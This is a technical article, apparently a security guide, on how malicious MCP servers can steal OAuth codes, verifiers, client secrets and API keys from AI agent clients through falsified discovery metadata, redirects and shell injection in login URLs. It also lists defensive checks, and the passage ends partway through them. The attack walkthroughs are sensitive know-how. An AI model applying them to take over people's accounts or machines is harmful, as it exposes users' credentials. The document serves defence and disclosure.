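# Credential theft when an AI agent connects to an MCP server, and how to scope and store tool credentials

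## How an MCP client signs in to a server, and what it hands over

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a openly published set of rules that AI applications follow to work with outside tools, data and services. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An AI agent can use an MCP connection to read a mailbox, query a customer database or change files in a company's cloud storage.

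Most useful tools need a credential, such as a key or a token, that gives access to an account to whoever presents it. An attacker can steal the credential while the AI application is signing in to a tool, or later from wherever the application or the tool stores it. The attacker can then use the account directly, without going through the agent.

### Hosts, clients, servers and login services

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a system made up of a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application the user runs, such as a chat app or a coding agent. It creates an internal MCP client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the context it needs and not see into other servers.

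Signing in adds another party, the authorization server, a login service that authenticates the user and issues tokens. The MCP server's operator may run this service or use someone else's. MCP takes this arrangement from OAuth, the common web standard that lets one application act on a user's account at another without learning the password.

An MCP server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on the network. The client launches a local server as a process and exchanges messages with it over the process's standard input and output ("stdio"). For a remote server, the client sends each message as an HTTP POST request to a single address, a method the Model Context Protocol transport page calls Streamable HTTP.

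How credentials reach an MCP server depends on the transport. The main rules currently in force are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of revision 2026-07-28. In the specification, MUST marks a binding requirement, and SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. Authorization is optional, but a server that uses it over HTTP SHOULD follow the OAuth procedure. A stdio server SHOULD NOT, and instead takes its credentials from the environment, the named text values that a process inherits when it starts. For instance, a local server for a code-hosting service typically reads an API key from an environment variable and sends it to the service with every call. The user sees no login page, and whatever program the host starts receives the key.

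Many remote servers skip the OAuth procedure as well. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected candidates from two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth and 2,312 (29.00%) took a static token or API key. Nearly half of the servers that required a credential therefore took a static one. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, so the 40.55% figure overstates how many real accounts are exposed. However, one sampled server exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a company's internal system to anyone who connected.

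### Two exchanges that share the name "handshake"

Descriptions of MCP use "handshake" both for the protocol's opening exchange and for the sign-in, and revision 2026-07-28 treated the two very differently.

Through revision 2025-11-25, a client began with an `initialize` message that stated its protocol version and capabilities. Over HTTP, the server could reply with a session ID, which the client then attached to every later request. Revision 2026-07-28 removed both the opening exchange and the session ID, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*. MCP is now stateless. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities in a `_meta` field, so any copy of the server can answer it. To learn a server's features in advance, a client may call `server/discover`, which every server must implement.

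A client still signs in through an OAuth exchange that ends with a token. The heading "No handshake or sessions" in the release announcement refers to the MCP connection, while the "initial authorization handshake" on the authorization page of the same revision refers to this sign-in. Making the protocol stateless changed little for the token, because clients have had to send it with every HTTP request, even within one session, since the first authorization rules in revision 2025-03-26. The change did remove the session ID, which a careless server might have accepted as proof of who was calling.

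### One sign-in, step by step

Suppose the user of a desktop coding agent adds a document server at `https://files.example.com/mcp`. The server's operator uses a login service at `https://login.example.net`, and the agent's maker owns `agent.example.org`. Under revision 2026-07-28, sign-in works as follows.

The client sends an ordinary request with no token. The server refuses it with HTTP status 401 and adds a header that holds the address of a further document and the permission, or scope, that the request needs:

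```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="documents:read",
  resource_metadata="https://files.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

The client fetches that document, the protected resource metadata. If the header gives no address, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) has the client try two standard locations on the server, first one that includes the path `/mcp`, then one at the root. The document must name at least one authorization server, and if it names several, the client chooses one.

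```
{
  "resource": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.net"]
}
```

The address `https://login.example.net` is the issuer, the URL that identifies the authorization server. From it the client builds a second address, `https://login.example.net/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server`, and fetches the authorization server metadata. If nothing is there, it tries the equivalent address from OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. The document lists the places where the rest of the sign-in happens:

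```
{
  "issuer": "https://login.example.net",
  "authorization_endpoint": "https://login.example.net/authorize",
  "token_endpoint": "https://login.example.net/token",
  "code_challenge_methods_supported": ["S256"],
  "client_id_metadata_document_supported": true
}
```

Together, these two documents are the discovery metadata. During sign-in, the client sends every secret to an address it read in these documents, so the operator of a malicious server would want to falsify them.

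Next the client needs a client ID, a name by which the authorization server knows the application. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) sets an order of preference. If the agent's maker has already registered the application with this authorization server, the client uses that registration. Otherwise it uses a Client ID Metadata Document, if the authorization server supports them. The client ID is then the web address of a file, here `https://agent.example.org/client.json`, in which the agent's maker publishes the application's name and the addresses to which a login may return. The authorization server fetches the file and checks it. Because the file is public, the same ID works with any authorization server that supports these documents, and the client and server don't need to exchange a secret.

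In an older method, Dynamic Client Registration, the client posts its details to the authorization server and receives a new ID, sometimes with a client secret. Revision 2026-07-28 deprecates this method but keeps it as a fallback for authorization servers that don't support a newer one. If every automatic method fails, the client asks the user to type in the registration details.

Before opening the browser the client prepares PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), the check that ties the start of a sign-in to its end. It generates a long random value, the verifier, and computes from it a challenge:

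challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

SHA-256 is a one-way function: anyone can compute the challenge from the verifier, but nobody can feasibly work back from the challenge to the verifier. The client keeps the verifier to itself, stores the expected issuer beside it, and sends the user's browser to the login service with the challenge in the address. Without the usual character encoding, and with line breaks added, the address looks like this:

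```
https://login.example.net/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://agent.example.org/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  &scope=documents:read
  &resource=https://files.example.com/mcp
  &code_challenge=<the challenge>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=<a random value>
```

The `resource` parameter names the MCP server the client is requesting a token for. An authorization server that supports the parameter makes that MCP server the token's audience, the one service that should accept it. The authorization server returns the `state` value unchanged in its response, so the client can match the response to its request.

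The user logs in on the authorization server's page, sees which application is requesting access, and approves it. The password never passes through the agent. The authorization server then redirects the browser to `http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback`, an address on the user's machine where the client is listening, and attaches an authorization code, the `state` value and usually its issuer URL. Before sending the code anywhere, the client must compare that issuer with the one it stored.

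To exchange the code for a token, the client sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` value directly to the token endpoint, outside the browser. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. A thief who copied the code from the browser cannot redeem it without the verifier, and the browser carried the challenge but not the verifier. A limit of PKCE that matters a great deal for MCP is that it gives no protection if an attacker controls the token endpoint, because the client sends both the code and the verifier there.

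If the values match, the authorization server returns an access token and sometimes a refresh token, which the client can later exchange for new access tokens without troubling the user. The client now repeats its original request with the token attached:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: files.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_document
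```

Revision 2026-07-28 requires the token in this header on every request and forbids it in the web address. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token for this server and no other.

### Signing in without a user

A nightly job or an automated software build runs with no user present to approve a login. For these cases, the Model Context Protocol project publishes an extension that adds OAuth's client credentials flow. The application proves its own identity at the token endpoint and receives an access token, without using a browser, an authorization code or PKCE.

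The application can prove its identity in two ways. The simpler one is to send a client ID and a client secret with each token request, much like a username and password. The alternative is to send a JSON Web Token (JWT), a statement that the application signs with a private key it never shares. The JWT carries an expiry time and names the authorization server's issuer as its only audience, so an honest authorization server rejects a JWT that names a different audience. The extension's documentation recommends the JWT because a captured one soon expires, while a captured secret lets an attacker authenticate as the application, without any visible sign, until the owner changes it.

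The first authorization rules mentioned the client credentials flow, but later revisions dropped it, as *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization* (McAdams, 2025) noted when proposing its return. The proposal is now final, but adoption of the extension has lagged. In July 2026 Zuplo, a company that sells API gateways, described the extension as still a draft and found that no client in the official support list implemented it; the documentation for both ChatGPT and Claude ruled out machine-to-machine logins. The official TypeScript and Python kits do support it, so for now it mainly serves developers who write their own agents.

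### What a thief gains from each credential

These routes carry six kinds of secret. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) calls for short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime, so how long they last depends on the authorization server.

| Credential | Who receives it | How long it lasts | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | A local server, from its environment, or a remote server, from the client; then often the service behind the server | Usually until its owner replaces or revokes it | Use the service as the key's owner, with everything the key opens |
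| Client secret | The token endpoint | Until its owner replaces it | In the machine-to-machine flow, obtain new access tokens as the application; in a user's sign-in, impersonate the application, though a valid code is still necessary |
| Authorization code | The client, through the user's browser; then the token endpoint | A short time, and one use | Exchange it for the user's tokens, but only with the matching verifier |
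| PKCE verifier | The token endpoint, from the client that created it | One sign-in | Nothing alone; with the matching code, complete the exchange |
| Access token | The client, from the token endpoint; then the MCP server, on every request | Until it expires, preferably soon | Make calls within its scopes that look legitimate to the server |
| Refresh token | The client, from the token endpoint; afterwards only the token endpoint | Longer than an access token; for clients without a secret, the authorization server must replace it as the client uses it | Keep obtaining new access tokens after the first one expires |

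In the normal OAuth sequence, an MCP server receives only one of the six items, the access token, which has an expiry, a list of scopes and, where the authorization server supports it, a single audience. An API key often has none of these limits. The client secret and the refresh token, the most valuable items, should go only to the token endpoint, so the arrangement is safe only if the client has the right address for that endpoint.

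### Authorization in the five revisions

The first MCP specification, revision 2024-11-05, left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol and let clients and servers agree on their own schemes (Model Context Protocol, 2024). MCP later added an OAuth framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and each subsequent revision changed it.

| Revision | Changes to authorization |
|---|---|
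| 2024-11-05 | No common scheme |
| 2025-03-26 | First framework, on OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients and Dynamic Client Registration as a recommendation; an MCP server could act as its own authorization server |
| 2025-06-18 | MCP servers became OAuth resource servers and had to name their authorization server in protected resource metadata; clients had to send the `resource` parameter |
| 2025-11-25 | Client ID Metadata Documents became a recommended way to register; discovery through OpenID Connect and step-by-step requests for scopes arrived |
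| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check any issuer that comes back with the code, and must tie stored client credentials to the issuer they came from; Dynamic Client Registration became deprecated |

The largest change came in June 2025. Under the earlier 2025-03-26 rules, a client used the MCP server's own address to work out where to log in (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It removed the path and looked for metadata at the root of the same host. If it found none, it used standard paths on that host, such as `/authorize` and `/token`. The June revision replaced this with a pointer that the server supplies and that can lead to any host (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist, wrote on the day of release that MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins. A company could now use one existing login service for all its MCP servers. Token theft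 was already a recognised risk, since *Key Changes* gives the purpose of the `resource` parameter as stopping malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

Dhamsania (2026) argues in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that any server from the protocol's first year probably rests on assumptions the specification has since abandoned. This is a reasonable inference from the dates, not a measurement. Before Dynamic Client Registration was deprecated, Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers advertised it, so clients will probably keep encountering it for some time.

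### How this differs from logging in to a website

When a shop adds a "Sign in with Google" button to its website, its developer sets up the connection once. The developer chooses Google, registers the shop, stores the client secret on the shop's own machine, and takes Google's addresses from its documentation. Every customer's sign-in then follows the same path between the same two companies.

The maker of an MCP client cannot know in advance all the servers that users will add, which is the reason the 2025-03-26 MCP specification gave for automatic registration. The client often runs on the user's own machine, where it cannot reliably keep a client secret, so much of the protection comes from PKCE and strict limits on where the authorization code can be sent. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth dealt with clients of this kind.

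Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that a typical deployment involves more than a user and one application. In 81 of the 119 servers (68%), the MCP server was itself an OAuth client of another service, so signing in once created a second credential, which the server held out of the user's sight. All 119 supported Dynamic Client Registration, and the team had to leave out 316 others behind strict company access controls, so the share describes openly reachable servers better than internal ones.

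The biggest difference from the shop's website, where the developer chose the login service, is that in MCP the server that requires the token specifies it. A walkthrough by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, defends this design on security grounds, arguing that with a fixed lookup an AI model never has to guess the login address and can't be tricked into using a false one. The argument holds when the server's operator is honest and the risk is that misleading text could fool the model. It doesn't hold when the operator is the attacker, because the operator writes the document that the client looks up.

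## How a malicious server captures credentials during sign-in

Suppose an attacker sets up an MCP server at `https://notes.attacker.example/mcp` and advertises it as a tool for searching documents stored with a well-known provider. The provider's real login service is `https://login.example.net`, and the attacker wants tokens for users' accounts there. The client gets the sign-in location from the attacker's server and later sends its secrets to the token endpoint it finds that way. Exploiting this works better for the attacker than a fake login page, because some users would notice the page's wrong address.

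A mix-up attack makes a client send one authorization server's code or credentials to another. According to Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, MCP is especially prone to this attack because one host may hold registrations with a dozen authorization servers, often discovered at run time. The attacker only needs to make the client attribute a response to the wrong service, which doesn't require breaking any cryptography.

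The attacker can falsify the authorization server metadata in two ways:

| | Honest sign-in | Attacker's own issuer | False issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the client fetches the document | `login.example.net` | `login.attacker.example` | `login.attacker.example` |
| Issuer in the document | `login.example.net` | `login.attacker.example` | `login.example.net` |
| Login page | `login.example.net` | `login.example.net` | `login.example.net` |
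| Token endpoint | `login.example.net` | `login.attacker.example` | `login.attacker.example` |

### A genuine login page with the attacker's token endpoint

The malicious server answers the client's first request with a 401, as an honest server would, and names `https://login.attacker.example` as its authorization server. The client fetches the metadata from that address and finds a matching issuer in it. OAuth doesn't require an authorization server to keep all its endpoints on one host, so the attacker can list the provider's genuine login page beside a token endpoint of their own. The sign-in then runs as follows:

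| Message | Secret it carries | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| The client's first request | None | The malicious MCP server |
| The client's requests for the two metadata documents | None | The malicious MCP server, then the attacker's authorization server |
| The login address that the client opens in the browser | None; the PKCE challenge is not secret | The genuine login service |
| The user's login and approval | The password or other proof of identity | The genuine login service |
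| The redirect back to the client | The authorization code | The client, as intended |
| The client's token request | The authorization code, the verifier and any client secret | **The attacker** |
| The attacker's own token request | The same items | The genuine token endpoint, which returns the user's tokens to the attacker |

The user logs in on the right page, at the right address, and approves a request from an application they really use. Even a passkey, a login key that works only on its own website, doesn't help, because the domain and the login are real. hi120ki's *Weaponize the MCP* makes the same point about a related attack, in which a phisher lures users into approving a malicious application. The client may not detect anything wrong either, because the attacker can reply to its token request with a made-up token, which the malicious MCP server then accepts.

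The attacker also influences how much the stolen token can do. Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol requires a client to treat the scopes in the server's 401 response as authoritative for the operation it is attempting. The attacker can therefore use that response to request broad permissions, and the genuine approval page will show them to a user who already expects to grant this tool some access.

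### Metadata with a false issuer

An attacker who uses their own issuer risks being detected at the redirect. Many login services send their issuer URL with the authorization code, and a client that compares it with the issuer it stored will find `login.example.net` instead of `login.attacker.example`.

To avoid this, the attacker can write the genuine issuer into the false metadata. The client then stores `login.example.net` as the expected issuer, the genuine service returns the same value, and the comparison succeeds. The client then sends the code and verifier to the attacker's token endpoint, as before. The authorization page of revision 2026-07-28 states that the comparison gives no protection if the expected issuer came from an unvalidated source. A client can detect the false metadata earlier by comparing the issuer in it with the address from which it fetched the document, as the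 Model Context Protocol discovery page requires.

A false issuer can also expose credentials that the client already holds. Suppose the client previously registered with the genuine service and stored its client ID and secret under that service's issuer. If the attacker's document lists the same issuer and the client trusts it, the client looks up the old registration and sends the secret to the attacker.

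### A client that signs in with no user present

Stealing credentials from a machine-to-machine client is easier. The client reads the same two documents, then posts its client ID and client secret to the token endpoint, giving the attacker a long-lived credential in one message. The attacker doesn't need a convincing login page, so metadata with either issuer works, and no person is present to become suspicious.

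A nightly job may keep connecting to the malicious server without anyone watching. Even if the server was legitimate when the job was set up, an attacker who later takes it over can change its metadata.

### Why PKCE fails, and what else the thief needs

PKCE stops a thief who has only the authorization code. In a mix-up attack, the client sends the attacker both the code and the verifier in one message. When the attacker presents them to the genuine token endpoint, the verifier matches the challenge, and the service accepts the attacker as the original client. The code is still unused, because the client has sent it only to the attacker.

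Besides checking the verifier, the genuine service ties each code to a particular client ID and sends it only to a callback address registered for that ID. The callback restriction doesn't stop the attacker, because the attack relies on the code returning to the real client first. The client ID is harder to get around, and how much harder depends on how the client obtained it.

With a Client ID Metadata Document, the attacker can reuse the client's public ID without a secret, because a genuine service that supports the method accepts that ID. The attacker can also use a registration that the agent's maker arranged in advance, if the client fails to restrict it to the service that issued it. Dynamic Client Registration is less convenient for the attacker, who needs an ID that the genuine service knows, with the victim's callback address attached. If the attacker's authorization server invents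 an ID, the genuine service won't recognise it and will show the user an error instead of issuing a code. The attacker can easily get a recognised ID where the service lets anyone register, since, as hi120ki points out, open registration doesn't ask for a company name, a domain or contact details.

The `resource` parameter may be another obstacle. In this attack it names the malicious server, `https://notes.attacker.example/mcp`. The genuine login service might respond in one of these ways:

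- It refuses to issue a code, because it doesn't recognise the address. The attack fails.
- It issues a token with the malicious server as its audience. The attacker gets a token, but the provider's other services should reject it.
- It ignores the parameter and issues an ordinary token. The attack succeeds.

Clients must send the parameter whether or not the authorization server supports it, so its presence in a request doesn't show that the server enforces it. GitHub's advisory *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes a login component in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, that ignored the requested resource and issued every token for one fixed address. Restricting a token's audience also helps only if the service receiving the token checks it. In *MCP-SDK*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that servers built with the official TypeScript kit accepted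 tokens meant for other services, and that the new check is off by default.

The parameter may therefore stop some thefts of authorization codes, but a user can't count on it. It does nothing against the theft of a client secret, because the attacker writes a new token request and can name any resource in it.

### The flaw in the official Python SDK

In September 2026, the official Python SDK, which many developers use to build MCP clients, turned out to be vulnerable to these attacks. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that the maintainers' advisory, GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99, confirmed that affected versions could send the client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE verifier to an attacker's token endpoint. A malicious server could cause this either by naming the attacker's authorization server or by supplying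 metadata with the genuine service's name and a false token endpoint.

Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, tested the whole attack, including the last step of exchanging the stolen items for a valid access token at the real login service. The exchange matters because capturing a code doesn't prove that the service will accept it from someone else. Cycode says the token carries whatever permissions the application had.

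The flaw is in the SDK's OAuth "providers", the components that sign a client in. It affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. The severity scores are out of 10.

| Provider | Who signs in | Score | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| `OAuthClientProvider` | A user, in the browser | 6.5 | The new issuer checks apply, but the developer must clear old stored registrations once |
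| `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` | The application, with a client secret | 7.5 | Still exposed until the developer sets `issuer=` |
| `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` | The application, with a signed statement | 7.5 | Still exposed until the developer sets `issuer=` |
| `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` (deprecated, 1.x only) | The application | No separate score | Has no `issuer=` option, so the developer must replace it |

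An application is at risk if it uses one of these providers over HTTP, holds credentials for a real login service, and can connect to a server that its owner doesn't fully control. The flaw doesn't affect MCP servers built with the SDK, clients of local servers, or clients that attach tokens obtained another way. As of 29 September it had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, so a team that searches only for CVEs could have missed it.

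The fixed versions determine which login service to expect before fetching its metadata, and reject metadata that names a different one. This isn't enough for the two machine-to-machine providers, because the developer enters the client ID and secret in the program and the SDK has no record of who issued them. The developer can specify the issuer with the `issuer=` setting. According to the SDK's documentation, the client then builds token requests only from metadata whose issuer exactly matches the configured string, and otherwise stops with an error. If `issuer=` isn't set, the client uses whichever authorization server the MCP server directs it to.

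According to the advisory, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". A developer could easily miss this because version 1.30.0 gives only a standard deprecation warning, which Python hides by default. The documentation says the setting will become compulsory in version 3.0. Until then, an automated job that omits it can run on a patched version, pass a scan for old packages, and still send its client secret to an attacker.

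### What a thief gains from a client that signs with a private key

The two machine-to-machine providers have the same severity score, but an attacker gains much less from the one that uses a private key. The attacker's token endpoint receives only a signed JWT, and how useful that JWT is depends on its audience, which the SDK copies from the issuer in the metadata.

If the attacker used their own issuer, the JWT's audience is `login.attacker.example`, so the genuine service will reject it and the attacker gains only the client ID. If the attacker used a false issuer instead, the client signs a JWT for `login.example.net`, which the genuine service will accept. A JWT from the SDK's built-in signer expires after 300 seconds by default, and the attacker must exchange it for an access token before then. Each JWT also has a unique identifier, which an authorization server can check to prevent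 reuse.

This theft is still serious because the access token may outlast the JWT, and the malicious server can probably trigger another sign-in by rejecting the client's next request. But unlike someone who steals a client secret, the attacker needs the client to come back.

The SDK also accepts a ready-made JWT, which some companies obtain from a separate identity system. This option gives weaker protection because its helper returns the same JWT whatever audience the SDK requests. If the JWT's audience is the genuine service, an attacker who steals it through either kind of attack can use it until it expires. Setting `issuer=` prevents all of these thefts, because the client then doesn't request a JWT until it has found metadata for the right issuer.

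### The earlier report

Well before September, Felix Billières, a penetration tester who writes as Elliot Belt, had described an attack on the same SDK that combined a genuine login page with a hostile token endpoint. For *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, Billières built a malicious server and a test client that called the SDK's parsing functions. The server captured the authorization code, the verifier, the client ID and the client secret.

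This demonstration showed that the SDK would send a code and verifier to any address it read in the metadata, but it proves less than Cycode's. The login page in the published test was on Belt's own server, with a comment that it could be Google's, and the test stopped before anyone redeemed the code. Belt's server had also just assigned the client secret it captured, so the secret would have been useless at a real provider.

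Belt submitted the report to Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which agreed that the analysis was accurate and the attack viable but closed the report as a duplicate of issue #1721 in the specification's public repository. That issue was a request to make clients check the issuer returned with the authorization code. There was no patch at the time.

Treating the report as a duplicate was reasonable for the attack that Belt demonstrated. The false metadata in that test listed the attacker's own issuer, which matched the address the metadata came from. Comparing the two would not have caught the attack, but the check in issue #1721 could have. However, Belt had also found that the SDK never made this comparison, which an older OAuth standard already required and issue #1721 would not have added. Without the comparison, an attacker who used a false issuer could have passed the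 new check.

Belt also suggested requiring every endpoint to share the issuer's host. That would stop the simplest form of both kinds of false metadata, but it would also exclude legitimate services such as Google, whose login page and token endpoint are on different hosts.

On 25 March 2026, Emily Lauber wrote the Model Context Protocol proposal that led to the new issuer check, which became a rule in revision 2026-07-28 of the specification. Three days after that revision came out, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* reported that this SDK version, which implements the previous revision, still did not validate the issuer, although it always sent the `resource` parameter. The fixed versions came out on 7 September. Until then, anyone who read the public issue or Belt's article could have learned how to attack clients that had no fix available.

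### Redirects to another host

A client can also start with the right address and then follow a redirect to the wrong one. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK published an advisory for such a flaw, CVE-2026-111769. Cornelißen explains that when a server redirected the client to another domain, the SDK forwarded custom headers, such as one holding an API key. With status codes 307 and 308, which require a client to repeat its request unchanged, it also sent the body. In an OAuth request, the body may contain a refresh token and a client secret.

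The flaw affects versions of the older package up to 1.31.0 and versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the newer client package. Versions 1.32.0 and 2.3.0 fix it by making the client follow redirects only within the same origin (the same scheme, host and port). GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes the same flaw in the Python SDK. A malicious MCP server gains little by redirecting a key it has already received. The danger is greater when an attacker can make a legitimate server or login service redirect the client elsewhere, because the original address may have passed all the client's checks.

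### A login address that runs commands

The attacks described so far use the client's messages to steal credentials for one service. Some clients also mishandle the login address, which lets the attacker take over the user's computer.

To open the login page, a client passes the address from the metadata to the operating system. If it uses a command shell to do this, the shell may run part of the address as a command. In July 2025 researchers disclosed such a flaw in mcp-remote, a program that links hosts to remote MCP servers. Zealynx's *mcp-remote OAuth shell injection (CVE-2025-6514)* rates it critical and describes how a malicious authorization endpoint could run operating system commands during connection setup.

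Other clients had similar weaknesses. Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) showed that connecting Claude Code or Gemini CLI, two coding agents, to a malicious server could give an attacker control of the user's machine. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* reports MCP sign-in flaws affecting VS Code, Windsurf, MCP Inspector and several other clients, and says the research led to four CVEs.

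More than a year after the mcp-remote flaw, Pillar Security found nearly the same bug in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. It reported the bug privately on 29 August 2026 and published its findings on 19 October. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) traces the fault to `open`, a widely used package that opens web pages. On Windows and its Linux subsystem, the package inserted the login address into a command for PowerShell, the Windows shell, without neutralising special characters. Its maintainers had known of the risk since 2023 and had fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode was still using an older release.

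The usual defence, accepting only addresses that begin with `http` or `https`, doesn't stop this attack, because an attacker can place the command inside an otherwise ordinary HTTPS address. OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, added that check in version 1.18.33, but it was the update to the `open` package that fixed the vulnerability. Poireault (2026) reports in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that Pillar's researchers recommend keeping untrusted addresses out of shells and passing them to the browser as plain arguments.

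The flaw affects versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Pillar proposed a severity score of 9.8 and said the attack needs no additional interaction from the user, but the developer must first start the sign-in. Adding the server to the configuration or opening a session doesn't trigger the flaw. The attack is therefore less automatic than you might expect from the score, though developers normally sign in to a new server.

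Anomaly released the fix on 28 September without a CVE or an advisory, so vulnerability scanners don't flag the older versions. Its security policy places user-configured MCP servers "outside our trust boundary". That is fair for local servers, which already run as programs on the user's machine. The position is much weaker for remote servers, which are supposed to receive requests and return results. A developer may add a remote server precisely because it can't run code locally, and the server's owner can change after the developer has added it.

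A command that runs this way has the same access as the developer. It can read the API keys in environment variables and the tokens that other tools have stored on disk, so signing in to one server may expose every credential on the machine.

### A key that the user hands over

In the simplest theft, the operator of a malicious server asks for an API key, perhaps in the setup instructions, and the user pastes it into the host's configuration. The client then sends the key to the server as instructed, so the theft doesn't require any flaw. The operator's request looks normal because many honest servers take keys in the same way.

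The exchange has no authorization server, so the checks on issuers, codes and audiences do not apply. An encrypted connection proves only that the key went to the domain the user entered. A malicious local server can send the key anywhere on the network.

The theft may also be hard to detect afterwards. A tool that searches a mailbox needs the mailbox credential, so it is normal for the mail service to receive calls from the server operator's machine. If the operator copies the credential and makes a few extra calls from the same machine, the service may be unable to distinguish them from the user's own searches.

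Users get limited help in judging whom to trust. According to Real Python (2026), the official MCP registry verifies a publisher's identity through a GitHub account or control of a domain, but nobody reviews what a listed server does, and publishers don't have to sign their code. A dishonest operator can pass the identity check under their own name, publish a tool that works as advertised, and keep a copy of every key that users send.

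## What a client should check before it sends a credential

When an attacker relies on false discovery metadata, the client can usually detect the attack before sending anything secret. But no check in the client can protect a user who gives an API key to a dishonest operator. The checks below follow the order of a sign-in under revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol.

Three variants of the attack show how much protection each check gives. As in the earlier example, the genuine login service is `https://login.example.net`. The malicious MCP server instead names `https://login.attacker.example`, whose metadata lists the attacker's token endpoint.

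- Variant A: A user signs in. The metadata lists the attacker's own issuer beside the genuine login page.
- Variant B: A user signs in. The metadata falsely lists the genuine issuer, again beside the genuine login page.
- Variant C: An application signs in with no user present and sends a client secret or signed JWT straight to the token endpoint. The metadata may list either issuer.

### 1. Fix the expected issuer where you know it

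A developer who holds a client secret knows which authorization server issued it. The client should keep that server's issuer URL in its configuration and build the metadata address from it. If the MCP server names a different authorization server, the client should stop without sending the secret.

The Model Context Protocol specification's registration page states that a client using credentials a developer arranged in advance SHOULD report an error if the MCP server no longer lists the authorization server that issued them.

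The client must make the comparison in step 3 to catch Variant B. If it follows the server's pointer and only compares the `issuer` field in the resulting document with its configuration, the two will match, because the attacker copied the genuine name into that field.

A company that approves MCP servers for its staff can record the right issuer with each approval, but a general-purpose chat app can't set the issuer in advance for a server its user has just found.

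### 2. Restrict what discovery may fetch

During discovery, the client fetches addresses supplied by the MCP server. A malicious server can supply an address inside the client's network to reach systems the attacker cannot contact directly. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF). Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of `169.254.169.254`, where cloud machines obtain their credentials. If the client fetches that address and includes details of the response in an error message, the attacker may obtain cloud credentials without any sign-in.

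The guidance requires clients that run on a server to consider this risk, and recommends these measures:

- Refuse `http://` addresses, except on the local machine during development.
- Refuse private and reserved addresses. These include internal network ranges such as `10.0.0.0/8`, the addresses a machine uses to reach itself, and `169.254.0.0/16`, which covers the cloud credentials address. The same applies to their IPv6 counterparts.
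- Apply the same rules to every redirect.
- Connect to the IP address that passed the check, because an attacker's domain can resolve to a public address during the check and a private one a moment later.
- On a server, consider sending discovery requests through an outbound proxy that blocks internal destinations.

Developers should use an established library or proxy for the address check. Attackers can write an address in octal, hexadecimal or IPv6 form, which home-made parsers often miss. A company whose login service has a private address will need an exception, preferably limited to that host.

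Some software has lacked these protections. According to CraftedSignal, the mcp-security framework processed untrusted discovery addresses without verifying them when Dynamic Client Registration was on (CVE-2026-45609).

This step doesn't stop Variants A, B or C, because the attacker's login service can have an ordinary public HTTPS address.

### 3. Compare the issuer in the metadata with the one you looked up

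The `issuer` in an authorization server's metadata document MUST be identical to the issuer from which the client built the document's address. If the two differ, the client MUST NOT use the document. Section 3.3 of RFC 8414, the standard for authorization server metadata, requires this check, and revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol specification repeats it. The protocol's discovery page applies the same rule to OpenID Connect documents.

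The check stops Variant B. The client looked up `https://login.attacker.example`, the document lists `https://login.example.net`, and the client discards it before opening a browser.

The client must compare the whole issuer, including any path. One login service may host many organisations under addresses such as `https://auth.example.com/tenant1`, so a client that compared only host names could accept one organisation's metadata in place of another's. If the issuer has a path, the client may have to try three standard locations for the metadata, but the document at each should contain the same issuer.

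Variant A passes this check because its metadata correctly identifies the attacker's service.

### 4. Choose stored credentials by issuer

If a client stores one client secret for each MCP server, an MCP server's new owner could name a different authorization server, and the client might send the old secret there.

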